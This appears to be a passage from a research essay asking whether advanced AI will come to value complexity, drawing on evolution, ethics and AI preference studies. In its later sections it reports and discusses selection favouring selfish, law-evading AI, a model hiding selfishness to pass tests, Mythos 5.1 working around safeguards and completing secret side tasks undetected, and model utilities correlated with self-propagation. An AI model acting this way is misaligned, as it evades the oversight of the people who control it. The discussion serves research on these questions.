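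The desire for sex is an even clearer case. It evolved because sex led to children, yet people use contraception to have sex without having children. The desire for company probably evolved because people who lived in groups were safer and better fed. Yet someone living alone in a safe city, with a supermarket next door, can still be desperately lonely. That person wants friends, and a better chance of survival would not make up for not having them.

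Selection has favoured reproductive success in every organism for billions of years, but few people want as many descendants as possible. Many want children, but most men never try to donate sperm, though it could give them dozens with little effort. If evolution hasn't made people want to maximise the one outcome it always favours, it would be odd to assume that it made them want complexity, which it favours only sometimes and usually as a means to something else.

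The easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it is trying to win, even though it only executes instructions. Likewise, biologists often predict an animal's behaviour well by assuming that it is trying to reproduce. This works when conditions resemble those in which the behaviour evolved. When conditions change, as they did for humans with the invention of chocolate and contraception, the prediction fails and we can see what the animal wanted all along.

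Evolved desires carry some information about the past. A liking for sugar is good evidence that sweet foods once helped people survive. So if complexity reliably signaled something useful, such as a chance to learn, evolved minds might have come to like it.

### How much complexity people like

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in the 1960s and 1970s that people like moderate complexity best. In his account, very simple things bore people and very complex ones overwhelm them, so a graph of liking against complexity looks like an upside-down U.

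Much of the support comes from research on music. *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research and classed 50 as compatible with an inverted-U curve, five as mixed and two as incompatible. The standard for compatibility was generous, because in 35 of the 50 studies liking only rose or only fell, which the review counted as one half of the curve. Some of the studies varied how familiar the music was rather than how complex. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* found the full curve for predictability in two large samples. Listeners preferred small surprises in melodies that were otherwise easy to predict and larger ones in melodies that were not.

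The preference for a middle level of complexity appears in babies and in at least one other species. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, found that babies of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were very predictable or very unpredictable. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, let 12 budgerigars and 32 people choose what to hear by sitting on a perch or standing on a mat. The birds stayed for an average of 109 seconds with patterns that changed every few repeats, 94 with a pattern that never changed and 79 with random notes, but they stayed longest, 129 seconds, when there was no sound. People stayed almost as long with the random notes (6.1 seconds) as with the changing patterns (6.3 seconds).

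Average ratings of pictures can suggest a preference that hardly anyone has. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, asked 30 people to rate 144 computer-generated images and found Berlyne's curve in the average ratings. But when they grouped people by their ratings, 20 tended to like the images less as complexity increased (a correlation of −0.79) and ten tended to like them more (0.87). Two such groups can produce an average that peaks in the middle. As a hypothetical example, if the 20 gave simple, medium and complex images scores of 7, 6 and 2, and the ten gave them 2, 5 and 6, the averages would be 5.3, 5.7 and 3.3. Medium images would have the highest average, although neither group liked them best.

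*Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity* (Mather, Aleem and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 106 people. The levels of complexity they liked most clustered in the middle, but they split over whether they most disliked very simple or very complex images. About two-thirds of them fell into one of two distinct groups according to their tastes in symmetry and complexity.

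*A systematic approach to study preferences for complexity at different levels* reports the experiment closest to McShea's definition, in which 340 people judged displays that varied in how many colours, shapes and sizes they contained. On average, people preferred more colours but fewer kinds of shape and fewer sizes. They were more likely to prefer each kind of complexity when the display was orderly. Krpan and van Tilburg (2022), in *The Aesthetic Quality Model*, similarly found that people judged black-and-white patterns most beautiful when they were complex but not random, apparently because such patterns seem to require skill and creativity, which would mean that viewers were partly admiring whoever made them.

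Culture may matter too. *A cross-cultural comparison of aesthetic preferences for neatly organized compositions* (Van Geert, Ding and Wagemans, 2024) compared 356 Dutch speakers with 220 Chinese speakers. Both groups tended to prefer the more orderly images, but the relation between complexity and preference seemed to differ.

The studies with the most images don't show a general preference for complexity either. In *Less is more*, Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) used 1,118 people's ratings of 4,914 photographs. They estimated how much energy the visual system needs to process each photograph by counting the active units in an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects. People liked the more demanding photographs slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.16). Tang and colleagues suggest that Berlyne's curve may reflect a balance between the benefit of new information and the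 energy needed to process it, but they estimated only the energy. *Differential effects of visual complexity in firm-generated content on consumer engagements* analysed 85,975 images on a Chinese social media platform. Images with more pixel-level complexity received more likes. For object-level complexity, likes were lowest in the middle, the reverse of Berlyne's prediction.

People have some taste for complexity, but it usually has an upper limit, depends heavily on order and varies from person to person. That is unlike wanting as much complexity as possible. These experiments also measure what people enjoy seeing or hearing for a few seconds, not what they want to exist. People can want a beetle species to survive even if beetles bore them, and can want a simple tax return even if they love intricate music.

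Having complex values is also different from valuing complexity. A commenter on *Complexity based moral values* compares this difference to the one between truth and consistency. True beliefs are consistent, but someone who aims only at consistency may change a true belief to fit a false one. An agent that aimed only at complexity could similarly lose friendship and art.

### Is the more evolved thing better?

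Evolution alone can't show that complexity is good. As David Hume had recognised by 1740, premises that state only what is the case don't entail a conclusion about what ought to be the case. Some people might try to avoid the question of wants by arguing that evolution shows complexity to be good, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise this and act on it, but the first step of that argument must assume some value.

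Herbert Spencer, the most famous target of this objection, held that conduct is better the more evolved it is. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore replied that "more evolved" can't mean "better", because a person who knows that something is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good. The same is true of "more complex". Moore called the attempt to define goodness as a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

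The biologist T. H. Huxley, who accepted evolution as fully as Spencer did, objected on moral grounds in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. Immoral impulses evolved as well as moral ones, he said, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He also saw that the fittest organisms need not be the most complex. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he suggested, the fittest might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. The following year he added an introduction comparing civilisation to a garden, which exists only because a gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over.

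Several defenders of evolutionary ethics think the supposed fallacy is no obstacle. Richards (1986) argues that humans evolved rules for practical reasoning as well as rules of logic. One of the practical rules lets people infer "I ought to do it" from "this action would benefit the community". Someone who sees a drowning child and concludes that they ought to try to save it is reasoning correctly by that rule. But humans may also have evolved a rule that favours relatives over strangers, and having evolved wouldn't make that rule right. Richards explains how people infer obligations from facts, but not why they should trust every rule they evolved.

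The best reply starts from Hume's own view that values are projections of human desires, and that moral values come from desires aimed at the common good. Curry, in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, argues that evolutionary biology and game theory explain why humans have such desires, and that no version of the fallacy rules out an ethics based on them. This argument derives values from desires people already have, not from an evolutionary trend.

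That is a reasonable basis for human ethics, but it makes the forecast about AI less plausible. If values depend on desires that evolved in a cooperative primate, an agent with a different history may not share them. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, quotes an even more radical view that he and Edward O. Wilson put forward in 1985, that ethics is an illusion that evolved in humans because it makes them cooperate. An AI would have no obvious reason to share the illusion. The desires that Curry and Richards describe are also for the good of a community, and making things simpler can serve that good.

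Hume's objection applies only to versions of the forecast that first infer from the trend that complexity is good, then conclude that advanced AI will value it. "Advanced AI will value complexity" is a prediction, and a prediction can follow from facts alone. But a forecaster who infers it directly from the trend still has to explain how a trend would produce a desire.

### One word, several quantities

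The argument also works only if "complexity" means the same thing in the premises and the conclusion. The premises rely on what biologists have measured, usually the number of kinds of parts or the differences between them. But people who hope that AI will preserve living things need the conclusion to be about a property that a living forest has and a scrapyard lacks.

| Meaning of "complexity" | Has it risen in evolution? | What could satisfy an AI that valued it |
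|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of parts | The maximum has | A scrapyard with enough kinds of scrap |
| Functional information | Probably for some functions, but nobody can calculate it for a whole cell | Anything that performs the chosen function exceptionally well |
| Logical depth | Plausibly, but nobody has measured it in organisms | A sufficiently detailed recording |
| Moderate unpredictability, as in Berlyne's curve | The question has no single answer, because predictability depends on the observer | Patterns that the AI can still learn |

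No row combines a well-measured rise with a value that would clearly protect living things. An AI that specifically valued living, functioning organisms would protect them, but that preference is much narrower than one for complexity. A rise in the number of cell types is no more evidence that an AI would value living organisms than that it would value variety in nonliving material.

The meaning of "complexity" can also shift during an argument. When a commenter asked Dmytry, who wrote *Complexity based moral values*, which measure of complexity he meant, he suggested the size of a thing's representation in a person's head. He thought this might explain why people care less about strangers, whom they picture in little detail. But measured by the number of cell types, a stranger is as complex as a friend. If people value complexity in Dmytry's sense, what they value depends on how well they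 know something, and the history of life gives no reason to think that this kind of complexity has been rising.

### What the evidence does to the odds

An argument with a weak step could still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule says how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the forecast is true / probability if it is false).

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the forecast that advanced AI will value complexity. If they learn something that is twice as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. Evidence nine times as likely if the forecast is true would instead raise the probability to 50%. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves it at 10%, however impressive that evidence is in other respects.

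The rise in life's maximum complexity does not seem to be evidence about what AI will value. We would expect the rise if life spread passively from a simple start, and we would expect it equally whether AI comes to value complexity, paperclips or nothing at all.

A driven trend might be slightly better evidence, because some common cause could conceivably push organisms towards complexity and minds towards valuing it. Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that life has a general drive towards complexity. They give the forecast a 12% chance if the drive exists and 8% if it doesn't, which averages to the same 10%. If palaeontologists then discover fossils that are twice as likely with a drive as without one, the probability of a drive rises from 50% to 67%, but the probability of the forecast rises only to 10.7%. Even proof of a drive would raise it only to 12%.

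These numbers are invented, but the limit they illustrate is general. Evidence that is twice as likely if a biological theory is true isn't necessarily twice as likely if a forecast about AI is true. If the fossils matter to the forecast only as evidence for the drive, then no number of them can raise the forecast's probability above what it would be if the drive were certain. Someone who thinks a drive would make the forecast very likely can reasonably raise their estimate much more, but their reason for thinking that can't come from fossils.

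### The premise that would rescue the argument

One way to supply that reason would be to show that any process that builds complex things through repeated small improvements also makes them value complexity. Evolution, the obvious test case, gives this idea little support. Most organisms, including trees and bacteria, have no wants as far as anyone knows, and people like complexity only in moderation.

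The forecast that advanced AI will value complexity would follow if the process that produces it favoured systems that value complexity for its own sake, and if those systems kept this value as they became more capable. It would follow even if evolution had been making life simpler. Greater capability alone wouldn't give AI systems this value if the orthogonality thesis is true and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Evidence for these conditions would have to come from how developers train and select AI systems, and from how those systems behave.

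## What shapes the preferences of AI systems, and what tests of them show

Developers train large language models in two main stages. The models don't reproduce, and their training differs from natural selection in ways that matter for whether an evolutionary trend would carry over to them.

### From text to behaviour

A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds it text and has it estimate the probability of each possible next word. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is about 2.3 if *p* was 10% and about 0.7 if *p* was 50%. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it.

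In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. The program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released under two names with different safeguards. According to the report, Anthropic pretrained the model on web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. The company then trained it further, aiming to make it an assistant that follows a statement of values called Claude's constitution.

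Natural selection acts on random mutations and keeps or discards whole organisms. Training calculates a useful change to each weight and applies it to a single model, which leaves less room for the accidental differences that McShea and Brandon describe to build up. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so useless connections tend to fade. Like evolution, though, training rewards what an agent does, and the agent may end up wanting something else, as taste buds show.

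Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning rewards complexity as such. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of human writing, so any taste for complexity that a model picks up there would probably be moderate and variable, like people's. Reinforcement learning can accidentally reward elaborate answers if graders like them. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported that rewarding a model only for the length of its answers reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. A model may therefore write at length because long answers earned high scores, regardless of whether it prefers complexity in the world.

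### Do selfish models spread?

Competition among models is closer to natural selection, because companies copy and build on some models and abandon others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will favour selfish AI. He starts from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, since they differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones, and the more useful models spread.

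Suppose some companies tell their AI agents "don't break the law" and others say "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they do better whenever an undetected crime would benefit them, and rival companies have to adopt the same rule or fall behind. Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it helps an agent to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

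Agents with the weaker rule need only a small advantage to become the majority. If they start as 1% of all agents and companies make 10% more copies of them than of other agents in each generation, they become a majority within 49 generations and reach 99% within 97. Hendrycks expects that AI generations could eventually take minutes.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Which traits spread among AI systems likewise depends on who controls the copying and what they want. By the same arithmetic, if companies made 10% fewer copies of agents with the weaker rule, those agents would fall from 1% to less than 0.01% within 49 generations.

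Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI for its ability to kill. But competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems selfish and power-seeking if they "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision.

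Their reply describes current models better, because people still decide which ones to build and release. However, breeders can select only against faults they notice, and an AI might hide its selfishness to pass its tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already have been selfish, so it is circular to argue that selection made it selfish. That defends their claim about natural selection, but training could still have made the AI selfish. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, always to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing secret side tasks without detection, so monitoring might miss exceptions to this pattern.

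Neither argument implies that AI will value complexity. In Hendrycks's account, selection favours whatever traits get an agent copied, and a small, cheap model may spread faster than an elaborate one. Under domestication, AI would value complexity only if the people selecting it favoured that trait, deliberately or by accident. Boudry and Friederich note that forecasts of machine evolution go back to Samuel Butler in 1863, and that many relied on the outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence.

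Hendrycks discusses the possibility that AI systems might keep humans around because varied groups often make better decisions than individuals. He doubts that this would last once AI was better at all kinds of thinking, and compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. Variety helps a jury only if the different members know something. If three jurors are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who guesses at random lowers that to 90%.

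### Zeros, cars and simple rules

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning process to find simple solutions among those that fit its data, and it might seem to make AI prefer a simple world. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated the bias with pictures made of two parts, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. During training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could sort the pictures by either part. The networks relied on the digit, which is much simpler to recognise. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the researchers shuffled the digits, but hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles.

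This bias applies to the rule a network learns, not to the world that would satisfy it. "Make as many different kinds of object as possible" is a short rule that requires a complex world, whereas "Keep this desert exactly as a 300-page survey describes it" is long, because it includes the survey, but requires only a desert. A bias towards short rules could therefore favour making new kinds of object, or making nothing but paperclips. The bias also selects only among rules that fit the training data, and a single short goal would be a poor fit for the varied preferences in human writing.

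### Choosing between five hundred outcomes

The training method doesn't settle what a model prefers, so researchers have tried asking the models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

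They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that could account for the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)],

where Φ is the same normal probability as in Fisher's model of adaptation. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

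Larger models gave more coherent answers. Random choices would produce circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

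Mazeika and colleagues report a result that bears on Hendrycks's argument. They scored outcomes by how much each would spread copies of the AI or similar systems, and these scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, in some cases above 0.5. They call this work preliminary. The correlation also can't show that competition produced the preference, since a model could have learned it from human writing about survival or about AI.

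The experiment provides little evidence about whether models prefer complexity. One of the outcomes was the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, which wouldn't increase the number of species there. Another was an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The impact would destroy many kinds of organism, but it would also kill people, and a model may rank it low only because of those deaths.

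### Invented languages and water filters

Anthropic's tests are more relevant, because they relate a model's preferences to task difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on 3,600 tasks. Most resembled ordinary requests for coding, writing or analysis, and 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject. In each trial, the model was given two tasks and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic ran 50 rounds and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Another language model scored every task on seven qualities, including difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

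Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the strongest correlation between preference and difficulty. In this set of tasks, difficulty also correlated strongly with judged novelty (0.76) and judged complexity (0.83). Anthropic thinks the best interpretation is that the model prefers substantial tasks to trivial ones.

These correlations don't establish a preference for complexity, because the model might like hard tasks for some other reason. Difficulty and complexity have a correlation of 0.83, so if preference had a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty, its correlation with complexity could be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.90.

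Anthropic therefore altered some of the tasks. Mythos Preview had ranked constructing new languages highly, and its preference for constructing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology was just as strong. The preference was much weaker when the researchers reduced the language task to making a simple vocabulary list. Anthropic concluded that the preference depended on complexity and novelty, not the subject. This is better evidence than the correlations, but a vocabulary list is also easier and less original than a language, so the comparison doesn't isolate complexity.

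In September 2026, Anthropic reported a more careful test of Mythos 5.1. The researchers wrote families of tasks that differed in only one quality, then measured how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of alternatives. Mythos 5.1 strongly preferred tasks that called for invention over those that called for existing knowledge, and the more inventive the task, the stronger the preference. It preferred harder tasks only slightly, and it disliked the hardest ones more than its predecessor, Mythos 5, did. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and another recent model had shown a liking for constructed languages, but Mythos 5.1 did not. Because this taste varies so much between related models, it looks like a product of particular training choices rather than of intelligence in general.

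Even a strong preference for complex tasks would not show that a model wants a complex world. A mathematician may love hard problems and still hope to find a simple proof. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview had to choose between designing a cheap water filter and an art experience about how an animal senses the world. It chose the art, although it described the filter as more useful. It often turned down practical tasks, saying that good solutions already existed. A model could make these choices and still rank a world with clean water above a world with more art.

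### Firm answers to changing questions

A model's choices are evidence of a preference only if they don't depend too much on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to pick the option labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the option labelled B. The researchers interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Counting such cases as ties made the utilities fit the other choices better, which supports that interpretation. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or inserted long passages of code.

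Others are more sceptical of questionnaires for language models. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested surveys that try to identify a model's cultural values, and found that the answers changed considerably with the format of the questions. A forced choice between outcomes could have the same weakness, although they did not test preferences about complexity.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview ranked tasks similarly under most wordings of the question. These rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with its original ranking. When Anthropic asked which tasks were most helpful, the correlation fell to 0.48, which suggests that the model distinguishes between what it likes doing and what helps people.

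In another test, models chose between a small benefit to a user and a change they had suggested in how Anthropic treats them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the change 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it mentioned Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% with a note that training might make models undervalue their own welfare. Models are fairly consistent when the framing is fixed, but training may have taught them to give those answers. Mythos 5.1 itself raised this possibility in 93.9% of its responses in interviews about its situation.

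### A test of what models want in the world

None of these studies directly measures whether a model prefers a more complex world. A direct test could use the same kind of forced choice, with pairs of outcomes that are equally good for people but differ in complexity. It could measure complexity with two of McShea's measures, the number of kinds of parts and the number of kinds of interaction.

For example, each question could describe two distant planets where nobody lives. In one pair, both planets have the same mass of plants and 60 kinds of interaction between species, but one has 200 plant species and the other 20. In another pair, both have 50 species, but one has 300 kinds of interaction and the other 60. Using plants avoids differences in animal suffering. Similar pairs of lifeless planets with different numbers of minerals and chemical reactions would show whether a model values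 complexity itself or only life.

Every description should state that no person or AI will ever visit, observe or learn anything from the planets. Otherwise a model might choose the more complex planet because it would be interesting to study, which would be an instrumental preference. The descriptions should also be equally long and detailed, since a model might favour the more elaborate text. Each pair should appear in both orders and in several wordings, and the model should be able to answer that it has no preference.

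Researchers could then fit the choices with

ln(odds of choosing planet 1) = *b* + *c* ln(*P*₁/*P*₂) + *d* ln(*I*₁/*I*₂),

where *P* is the number of kinds of parts on each planet, *I* is the number of kinds of interaction, and *b* captures any habit of choosing the first option. If *c* is 0.18 and *b* is zero, a planet with ten times as many kinds of parts wins about 60% of the time. Detecting a preference of that size reliably would take about 190 pairs of each type, as it would with fossils, and asking about one pair 190 times would not be a substitute.

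| Pattern of choices | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| More complex planets win, living or lifeless, even if nobody can observe them | The model values complexity for its own sake |
| More complex planets win only if someone can study them | It values complexity as a source of knowledge |
| More complex planets win only if they have life | It values biodiversity, not complexity in general |
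| Planets win up to some level of complexity, then lose | It has a moderate taste like that of many people |
| The winner changes with the wording | The test has not found a stable preference |

Researchers should also check whether the model acts on its answers. They could ask an AI agent to lay out a simulated nature reserve using either a simple plan or a complex one, where both cost the same and meet the user's requirements equally well. They could then make the complex plan worse for the user in small steps, to see how much worse it can get before the agent chooses the simple one. Running both tests on copies of the model saved at different stages of training would help show whether a preference came from human writing or from reinforcement learning, and whether further training removed it.
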